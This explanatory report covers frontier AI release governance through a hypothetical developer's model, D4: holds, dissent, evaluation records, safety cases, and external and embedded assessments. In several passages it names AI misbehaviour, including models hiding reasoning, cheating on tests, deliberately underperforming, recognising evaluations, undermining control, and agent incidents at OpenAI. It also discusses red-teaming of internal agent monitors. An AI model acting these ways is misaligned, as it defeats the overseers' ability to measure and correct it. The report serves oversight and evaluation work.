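Dividing responsibilities well doesn't remove the pressure to launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Developers can tolerate some delay. In November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety measures could keep up.

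Dunmore makes its hardest decisions before it knows the test results. Its framework already names the tier, and Dunmore adds rules for what happens if D4 reaches that tier, who can lift a hold on the release, and how to treat doubtful results. Its standard rule is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule this out, as OpenAI has sometimes done.

A company can still rewrite its own rules. Five versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect between February and July 2026. Some of the changes were minor and others strengthened oversight, but a manager under pressure might be tempted to weaken the rules. Dunmore therefore tests each model under the version of its own policy that was in force when the full assessment began. Managers can make that version stricter, but only the board's risk committee can relax it.

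Stop authority at Dunmore covers releases as well as tests. The lead tester and the chief risk officer can each impose a hold alone, but only the committee can lift a hold on a release. This will cause some unnecessary delays, but if the company punished people for false alarms, they would soon stop raising real ones.

Staff also need a way to disagree. Anyone who worked on an assessment can write a dissent of up to two pages, and the risk officer must pass it to the committee unedited. The committee can overrule the dissent but has to record why, so that if the dissenter turns out to be right, Dunmore can find out what the committee missed.

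Some employees won't trust their managers with a complaint, so a board should hear their fears about safety before journalists do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025, staff could anonymously report breaches to the officer in charge of the policy, which was awkward if the complaint was about that officer. Anthropic has since added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. At Dunmore, reports go to a board member, and an outside firm removes names from them.

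The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include reminding staff of the whistleblower policy every year and surveying them anonymously about whether they feel able to raise concerns. Another example is not retaliating against anyone who gives regulators information about severe risks that they reasonably believe is true. Retaliation includes demotions, bad reviews and a hostile workplace as well as dismissal. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office to open its own whistleblower channel, which it did in November 2025. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel.

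### Two days at Dunmore

It is Tuesday of week 18, and D4's launch is four weeks away. The testers have just given the model professional security software.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 14:00 | D4 solves its twentieth network and reaches the tier | Nobody; the framework defines the tier |
| 14:10 | Testing stops while a security engineer checks the sandbox | Lead tester |
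| 14:30 | The release goes on hold, and fewer staff may use D4 | Chief risk officer |
| 15:30 | The heads of research and product and the committee's chair get the same one-page notice | Chief risk officer |
| 17:00 | The engineer finds the sandbox secure, and testing resumes | Lead tester and engineer together |
| 21:00 | Two testers who didn't run the test finish reading the transcripts and question one success | The two reviewers |
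| Wednesday, 09:00 | The head of product asks to lift the hold | Chief risk officer, who has no power to lift it |
| 11:00 | Executives recommend a release to vetted customers only, and one tester dissents | Heads of research and product |
| 16:00 | The committee receives the result, the request and the dissent | Chief risk officer |
| Thursday, 10:00 | With better instructions, D4 solves twenty-one networks | Nobody; the tests continue as planned |
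| 14:00 | The committee keeps the hold and sets conditions for lifting it | Risk committee |

The head of product has a reasonable argument. In the disputed network, D4 used a password that a tester had left in a file by mistake. Without that success, the score would be nineteen, just below the tier. A competitor is also about to launch a similar model.

But Dunmore agreed in advance to count disputed successes until a retest settled them. A score of nineteen also wouldn't show that D4 was below the tier, because chance could shift the score by about six networks. By Thursday the argument no longer matters, because D4 has twenty successes even without the disputed one. The committee refuses to consider the competitor's launch, since the framework doesn't list it as a reason to accept more risk.

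The dissenting tester thinks a vetted customer might resell access to criminals, and the committee can't rule this out. The committee requires Dunmore to check each customer's identity, limit the number of users on each account and watch for unusual activity. Dunmore must also finish the filters, have outsiders attack them and assess the risk again. Reaching a tier isn't a serious incident under the Code, so no reporting deadline applies.

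Dunmore meets the conditions in week 25, and the committee lifts the hold. The auditors later find that two engineers could still use D4 for nine hours after the hold began, because the access list updated only at night. Dunmore changes the system so that a hold takes effect at once.

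## What records turn test results into evidence?

Dunmore's auditors found the nine-hour gap in D4's hold because the access system kept a log. The company must also be able to show why it released D4, perhaps years later, to people who weren't there and have no reason to take its word for it. By then the testers may have left, and customers may be using a different version of the model.

### From a transcript to a decision

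A claim that a model is safe enough to release is several steps away from the raw record of a test. For D4's biology test, the steps are:

1. **Transcript.** D4 explains why a laboratory procedure failed.
2. **Mark.** The judge model passes or fails the explanation.
3. **Score.** D4 gets 120 of 200 questions right, with an interval of 50% to 70%.
4. **Finding.** The test can't show that D4 is below the specialists' level of 65%.
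5. **Claim.** With biological protections in place, the risk from selling D4 is acceptable.
6. **Decision.** The board's risk committee allows the release.

Each step from transcript to decision leaves something out and adds a judgement. An outsider who doubts the decision should be able to trace it back to any of the 200 transcripts. Readers of published AI results often can't do this, according to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a tool for tracking reporting gaps across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

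Dunmore adds a run number, the judge model and the marking code to the log it already keeps for every test. It also keeps a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the testers correct the marking scheme and mark the answers again, they keep both sets of marks and write down the reason. An outsider who found only the second set couldn't tell whether the testers had fixed a mistake or were trying to get a better score.

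### What the Code of Practice requires

Under the European Commission's Code, most of this goes into the model report, which a company sends to the AI Office. Three measures contain the main requirements:

- **Measure 7.2, reasons for proceeding.** The company justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.
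- **Measure 7.3, evidence.** The company gives all test results that bear on the risks. It describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compares the scores with human baselines and with other versions and settings. It also estimates the risk with safeguards and with the model's full ability drawn out, and admits the safeguards' limitations.
- **Measure 10.1, supporting documents.** The company keeps detailed descriptions of the model's design, its place in larger systems, its tests and its safeguards, and can produce them on request. It also keeps track of key decisions and of its reasons for choosing one method over another.

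Measure 7.3 also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples have to be random so that a company can't pick flattering ones. Five are enough to show a reader what the task is like, but not to find most faults. If D4 had refused 10% of the questions, five samples would include a refusal only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), compared with about 96% for thirty samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which a company may be unable to provide if it deletes its transcripts after writing the report.

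The AI Office normally gets the report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the report can come up to 15 business days late, but the company must immediately send its reasons for proceeding. Smaller companies can give less detail. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

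Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog of what changed and why. Suppose Dunmore states in its first report on D4 that the justification would fail if D4 gained a web browser. When Dunmore adds a browser six months later, version 2.0 has to contain a new assessment, and anyone with both versions can see which reasons have changed. Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep the supporting documents for at least ten years after release. Dunmore keeps the transcripts, code and settings for the same period because a description of a test is hard to check without them.

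### One complete record

The Code doesn't specify how much detail is enough. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a 28-item checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which they refined with comments from 23 experts in government, industry, academia and civil society. A report earns half a point on an item if it includes the minimum detail the checklist requires, and a full point if it also includes most of the further detail listed. For example, a labelled confidence interval earns half a point, and adding the number of test runs earns the other half.

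The information has to be in the model report itself, even if a benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

Some items apply only to certain tests. If people mark the answers, the report should say who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If there is no human comparison, it should explain why and offer another reference point. Those five items don't apply to D4's biology test, which leaves 23. Dunmore's record covers all of them:

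| STREAM item | Dunmore's entry |
|---|---|
| Ability and threat | Finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. Novices trying to grow a pathogen often get stuck at this point |
| Scores that would rule the ability in or out | 109 or fewer correct answers would be strong evidence that D4 is below specialist level; 110 or more would not. Set before the test |
| Sample question and answer | Attached, with the organism's name removed. Typical in difficulty |
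| Number of questions | 200, in 40 groups of five, drawn at random from a bank of 1,000 |
| Answer format and scoring | A written explanation, with one mark for the right fault and no part marks |
| Answer key | Written by two microbiologists and checked by two others, who removed 11 disputed questions |
| Judge model | Another developer's model, unmodified |
| Judge's method | Marking scheme and prompt attached. Three marks for each answer, with the majority deciding |
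| Check on the judge | It agreed with two biologists on 94 of 100 practice answers, failing four correct ones and passing two wrong ones |
| Model version | The release candidate with the fewest safeguards. Same underlying abilities as the version on sale |
| Safeguards during the test | None active, and no refusals |
| Elicitation | Highest reasoning effort, web search, and the best of nine sets of instructions tried on practice questions. Full prompt and limits attached |
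| Main result | 120 correct, or 60%. The average suits a test with one right answer per question |
| Uncertainty and runs | 95% interval of 50% to 70%, allowing for related questions. One run |
| Other conditions | With ordinary refusals on, D4 scored 56% and refused 13 questions |
| Human sample | 24 specialists with doctorates in microbiology or virology, recruited through six universities |
| Human scores | Average 65%, with an interval of 61% to 69%. Each person answered 50 questions |
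| Human conditions | Four hours, web access without AI, and a bonus for high scores. Most took about three hours |
| Conclusion and other evidence | D4 may match specialists, so Dunmore treats it as having reached the tier. Expert red-teaming pointed the same way |
| What would have changed the conclusion | 109 or fewer correct, with no serious help found by the red-teamers. Filed with outside auditors in week 15 |
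| Near-term forecast | Users will probably gain about four points within six months, and the next model will probably pass 65% clearly |
| Time to consider the results | Eight weeks, from week 17 to release in week 25 |
| Disagreements | One tester thought the test overstated the danger, because each question contains every fact needed. The risk committee read her note and kept the protections |

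The limit is 109 correct answers because that would put the top of the interval at 64.7%, just below the tier, while 110 would put it at 65.2%. Dunmore worked this out beforehand, so it couldn't later decide that 120 was low enough.

Dunmore used a rival's model as the judge because researchers have found that some models give higher marks to answers from models in their own family. The judge was slightly too strict in the practice check, so D4's real score may be two or three points higher, which strengthens the case for treating D4 as having reached the tier.

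### The same result reported badly

Dunmore could instead have published this:

> D4 scored 60% on our internal biology evaluation, below the expert baseline of 65%. We conclude that it does not provide expert-level help with biological weapons.

Both numbers are correct, but the conclusion is the opposite of the one in the full record. A reader of this version could no longer check:

- whether a gap of five points could be luck, without the number of questions or the interval;
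- whether D4 failed some questions only because it refused to answer;
- whether the judge's marks were right;
- whether the "experts" were experienced virologists or five students with ten minutes each;
- whether Dunmore chose its threshold before or after it saw the score;
- whether anyone on the team disagreed.

Omissions have affected real reports too. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked at a virology test in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, with one correct choice per question. When the test's makers asked the models to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report named the format but didn't explain that it might hide a difference. (The makers published their recommended format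 only after OpenAI's report came out.)

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its biological and chemical scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though one comparison was inexact because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, a regulator told that Gemini was somewhat better than the previous model would have a very different impression of the same results from one told that it was about as good as an expert.

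### The argument for release

A good record supports a finding about one ability, but a company still has to use such findings to reach a decision about the whole model. A **safety case** is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. The justification in Measure 7.2 of the Code serves much the same purpose, though the Code doesn't use the term "safety case".

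According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, safety cases for frontier models usually rely on one or more of three arguments: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (**inability**), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (**control**), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (**alignment**).

Dunmore would have liked to use an inability argument for biological weapons:

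1. A novice can't grow the pathogen without specialist help in finding faults.
2. D4 is worse than specialists at finding faults.
3. Therefore D4 can't get a novice past this barrier.

D4's score of 60% neither supports nor disproves the second claim, because the interval includes 65%. A score of 40% would have supported it, since the interval would have run from about 30% to 50%. But no score on this test could support the first claim, which depends on what experts know about laboratories. Even a score of zero would offer little reassurance if novices could manage without fault-finding help.

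Dunmore therefore has to use a control argument, which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The filters block requests for dangerous help | 3,000 independent attacks without a success | Someone publishes a method that gets through |
| Customers don't pass their access to others | Identity checks and limits on users per account | Dunmore finds accounts for resale |
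| Nobody steals the weights and runs D4 without filters | An outside security review | A break-in, or an employee copying files |

The third column contains the failure conditions that Measure 7.2 calls for, and Dunmore assigns someone to watch for each one. The biology test still matters because it shows how much harm could result if the filters failed. A less capable model could do less harm, so it could be sold with weaker filters.

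Writing the argument out also shows how much the conclusion depends on each claim. If Dunmore needed all three claims to be true and was 90% sure of each, it could be only about 73% sure of all three together (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), assuming the claims were independent. Managers who heard the three estimates in separate meetings might never notice that the combined confidence was lower.

McCaslin and colleagues describe safety cases as an excellent way to connect evidence with conclusions, though far more detailed than a model report needs to be. A company writing a case for release will naturally look for evidence that supports it, and a clear argument can still contain a false premise. Dunmore therefore asks someone who didn't write the case to challenge each claim before the committee reads it.

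### Models used only inside a company

STREAM doesn't cover the period when only employees can use a model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. The paper proposes a single report that would satisfy California law, New York law and the EU's Code. A company would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

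Their report covers two threats, a model that misbehaves and an employee who misuses it. For each, the company gives evidence about means, motive and opportunity, much as a detective would:

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Skill at software and AI research; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when a test tempts it; past cheating | Its permissions, and how well people monitor it |
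| An employee misuses it | How much more it helps than public models | Staff vetting; past security violations | Who has access, and what the logs record |

Delaney and colleagues would send the second row to regulators in a confidential annex, since a public account of how a company watches its staff could help a dishonest employee.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts disclosures into capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Some of its questions are unusually specific, such as how long models generally work without human steering, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models. It suggests reporting benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

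The questions about usage are probably the most valuable. Charnock and colleagues concede that the research benchmarks they recommend may be nearly saturated, but a regulator would learn a great deal from seeing human review fall from 90% of changes to 20%. Such a fall would also embarrass the company, and they admit that confidential reporting can't fully remove that concern. Still, a risk of embarrassment is a poor reason to keep a regulator uninformed.

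### How far companies meet these standards

The most detailed study of companies' promises came out in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere on each criterion would have scored 54%:

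| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could borrow established methods from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero for looking for unknown risks. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

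The study judged what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The study also set a demanding standard for such a young field. Still, a framework that outsiders can't check is of little use to a regulator, however careful the company is in private.

Model reports have shown similar gaps. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, among the most detailed of their time, against the STREAM criteria. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined figure suggests. The best-documented test in Google's report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in Anthropic's met 11 of 23.

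Only three companies in the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reported any elicitation. Anthropic and Google were clearer than OpenAI about which tests used which methods. Anthropic linked its methods to particular kinds of test, such as five attempts at each long virology task. Google gave time limits for its research tests, including 43 runs of 45 minutes each.

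Companies have made some progress since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Meta, which hadn't mentioned elicitation in the earlier comparison, now reported testing a version of its Muse Spark model without refusals. It also described its biological and chemical results as a lower bound where the model had no outside tools. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests but described the changes, so readers could judge whether the results still applied.

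The companies at the bottom of the table had changed little. The institute found no account of biological or chemical testing for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Z.ai stated which version it had tested but not how. None of these four companies had published a safety framework, and the expert panel gave all of them an F for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top grade, a C+.

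According to the index, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift study on the flagship model that the index examined. This makes the industry look slightly worse than it is, because Anthropic had run one on Mythos Preview, which the index didn't grade. The panel also found that companies with frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause. The institute relies mainly on public information, so it often can't tell whether a company tests badly or reports badly.

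### Reasons for keeping details back

Security is the most serious reason to limit disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) warns of information hazards (details that could help an attacker) and attention hazards (publicity that draws people towards a danger). It suggests three levels of disclosure for biological tests. Companies would publish their main findings, public benchmark scores and the study's limitations. They would share full threat models and detailed methods within trusted networks, and disclose specific weaknesses and private datasets only in private.

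This is a sensible way to handle a list of pathogens or a working jailbreak, but it doesn't justify most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. Learning that a test had 200 questions or that 24 specialists took it wouldn't help a terrorist. OpenAI and Anthropic also published human scores on the virology test, which Google omitted, and Google published labelled confidence intervals, which the other two omitted. If one company has safely published a detail about a test, the same detail is unlikely to be too dangerous for another company to publish.

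Sample questions are harder to publish safely, but a company can remove the dangerous words, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and publishing one question will hardly contaminate a private benchmark. If a detail is still too sensitive, STREAM lets the company show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead, without losing marks. Readers then don't have to trust the company alone.

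**Trade secrets** are a reasonable ground for withholding some elicitation methods, because a technique that improves a model's performance in a test may also improve the product. Companies have a weaker case for hiding how many attempts a model had. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing sensitive business details after a short delay, or reporting only proportions. Neither security nor trade secrets justify withholding the model report from the AI Office, which must keep it confidential.

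Companies often cite flexibility as a reason for not saying in advance which results would change a conclusion. Evaluation is a young science, and a company may want to weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues accept this, but suggest that the company publish an indicative set of results that would raise concern, which it could revise if it explained why. Dunmore's limit of 109 correct answers took an afternoon to work out and revealed nothing about D4.

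Time is short before a launch. McCaslin and colleagues kept many of their items to a few sentences and supplied a three-page template. Most of Dunmore's 23 entries were quick to write because the testers had noted the facts as they went. Reconstructing those facts in the week before release would have taken much longer, and some, such as the date Dunmore set its threshold, would have been impossible to prove.

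## When do internal results need outside confirmation?

D4 solved twenty-one of Dunmore's forty simulated networks, so Dunmore can't sell it without protections. Few outsiders would doubt that result, because it delayed a launch and cost the company money. They have more reason to doubt that all 3,000 attacks on D4's filters failed. Dunmore needs that result to release the model, so if the attacks were too easy to block, the company would have little incentive to find out.

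Outside confirmation is most valuable for results that favour releasing a model near or past a risk tier. It is also valuable for claims about what happens inside a company, such as how well it monitors its own AI agents, because nobody can check those by buying the product. It is rarely worth the expense for light tests during training, or for a model far below every tier.

### What outsiders can and can't add

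The simplest check is to repeat a test. Outsiders who reran Dunmore's forty networks would catch a mistake in how Dunmore ran them, but they could easily miss a flaw in the networks. They would learn more by building twenty new networks of similar difficulty. If D4 solved eleven, the result would be consistent with Dunmore's, but if it solved only four, the gap would be hard to explain by chance. Dunmore would then have to find out whether its own networks were too easy or had leaked into D4's training data.

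Outsiders can also check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR published its original review and an update covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It also promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could get a favourable review and then rewrite the report.

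Some companies need outsiders because they lack the right specialists. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company works with SecureBio, a group that specialises in biological risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

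An outside check can be too small for the claim it is meant to confirm. If a visiting team tries 300 attacks on D4's filters and none succeeds, the test could have caught a gross error. But 300 attacks are too few to confirm the much lower failure rate that Dunmore's own 3,000 attacks support, so Dunmore shouldn't advertise the result as confirmation of that rate.

Outsiders also tend to use the same kinds of test as developers, so a model that recognises a developer's tests may recognise an outsider's too. Outside findings also go out of date, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every audit conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

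### Who counts as independent?

Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a company must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test its model, in addition to testing by its own staff. Qualified evaluators know the risk well, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. They are independent if they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or for their management, and if the company doesn't control their conclusions or recommendations. The company's subsidiaries and associates count as part of the company.

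The definition doesn't ban fees, but it is difficult to say when a fee makes a group dependent on its client. A group with an annual income of €3 million could afford to lose a €150,000 contract with Dunmore. If Dunmore paid it €2 million a year, the group would find it much harder to write a conclusion that Dunmore didn't like.

Anthropic also thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Until such funding exists, a company can reduce this conflict of interest by publishing what it pays and paying the fee regardless of the result. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor,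 and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a developer.

The Code exempts a company from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one on the risk in question. The second is when the company started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. In either case, its model report has to explain why the exemption applies.

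The exemption for failed searches is necessary because a shortage of evaluators could otherwise stop a release, but it is easy to abuse. A company that offers a low fee and three days of access will probably attract no qualified evaluators. The AI Office should ask to see the terms of the company's call for evaluators as well as the dates.

### How much access do evaluators need?

The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it closely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make the term more precise. They look separately at what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. From these they build three access levels:

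| Level | What evaluators get | What they can conclude | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning, and get minimal information | The model has an ability or weakness that they managed to find | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | They also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each word, and get substantial information | A better estimate of the model's full ability and of where its safeguards are weak | A large jump in ability |
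| AL3 | They can examine all the internals, train the model further and get comprehensive information | The most accurate estimate of the risk | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Access levels matter most when a test finds nothing. If an evaluator at AL1 gets D4 to produce a working attack, she has shown that D4 is capable of it, and deeper access would add little. If she fails, D4 may still be capable of it. At AL3, she could train D4 briefly on practice tasks or examine its activations for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

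Deeper access can also reduce the number of queries a test needs. At AL1, an evaluator who wants to know how likely D4 is to choose the right answer to a question has to ask it repeatedly. If the true chance is 30%, she needs about 320 tries to estimate it to within five percentage points. At AL2, if D4 answers without reasoning first, she can ask once and read the probability directly.

Time is often the tightest limit. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the 20 business days the Code suggests for most tests. A team with five days can run tests it already has, but it can hardly design new ones, debug them and rerun them.

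In Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, the three levels match the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", though they expect the standards to change. By their reasoning, Dunmore should offer AL3 because D4's release depends on the results. Evaluators who can see the model's internals may work out how Dunmore built it, so they should work on Dunmore's own machines, as its testers do.

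### How much can an audit assure?

Even complete access to D4 wouldn't show an evaluator that customers get the same model, or that Dunmore's managers listened to their testers. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for audits of whole companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. They take less on trust and examine more of the organisation as the levels rise.

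AAL-1 represents the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

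An auditor who finds nothing wrong today is still assuming a good deal of honesty on the company's part. If Dunmore picks all the transcripts, an honest auditor can only report that those transcripts look fine. A company that wants outsiders to believe its results should therefore let them choose some of the samples, interviews and logs.

### The first embedded assessments

An **embedded assessment** gives outside evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually in the developer's offices. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases at frontier developers.

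In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. This is good evidence that an outside tester can help even a company with strong testers of its own. The exercise doesn't show how reliable the monitoring was overall, because one person examined only part of it.

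Because the review covered only some of Anthropic's monitors, even a thorough review could give no assurance about tests outside its scope. One of these was the January cyber test, and at the time Anthropic still hadn't noticed the break-in that happened during it.

The assessment at OpenAI followed the Hugging Face incident. In July and August, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days on site investigating how the agents had behaved. They lacked three things:

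- They couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't rerun it under changed conditions, as Anthropic did when it investigated its own incidents.
- They had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. A transcript records what an agent wrote and which commands it gave, but investigators need independent logs to confirm what happened on the machines.
- They didn't have enough people. There was so much material that they had to give substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

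These gaps weaken conclusions about why the agents acted as they did more than they weaken the basic account of what happened. The paper still treats both visits as evidence that outsiders can usefully review how a company uses AI internally. That seems right for the problems the evaluators found, but finding no problem in six days with limited data is little reassurance.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to next

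In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement in October, and OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table covers the three agreements with the clearest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
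| Size and length | Six people, in an ongoing arrangement | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine human control or their own alignment | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Limited in scope, with a list of employees they can talk to freely | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and records |
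| Company's power over the report | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | The same, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. METR has since reported on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's model development, and the findings prompted concern and calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A company with a veto might have been tempted to use it. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

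The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the OpenAI agreements that have become public. Outsiders can test a released model without working inside the company, so they embed largely to learn about models and practices they can't see from outside. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't tell the public anything about the results. The unredacted findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release.

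Other terms do more to protect Transluce's independence. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which pays only for computing, equipment and desks. It can appeal to the committee over access or redactions, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or refused. But OpenAI still decides on each access request and must approve the Transluce staff.

Delaying publication can be justified if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. But without a fixed limit, a company could keep asking for more time until the findings no longer mattered.

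Critics doubt that OpenAI has kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on the approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

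The critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered the access it promised, since Transluce itself describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Access to Slack matters too, because an outsider reading it before the Hugging Face incident might have connected what OpenAI's separate teams knew. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a fair middle view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcoming a voluntary programme with credible partners, though he thinks it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive pledged.

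### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

OpenAI's point about standards is only partly right. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The Forum has since outlined some conditions for embedded evaluations.

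Under that wording, how much access is enough depends on the question. METR's access at Anthropic looks broad enough for most questions. Transluce has a narrow question and will get the tests, transcripts and reasoning it needs to answer much of it, at least for released models. Apollo's questions are broader, since they include whether models undermine control while OpenAI's own staff use them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive answer. If so, Apollo's access would fall below the minimum for that question.

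Both assessors can at least tell readers about such problems. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its limitations publicly as essential. This right matters because a reader who knows that Apollo couldn't see certain records can discount a reassuring result instead of trusting it too much.

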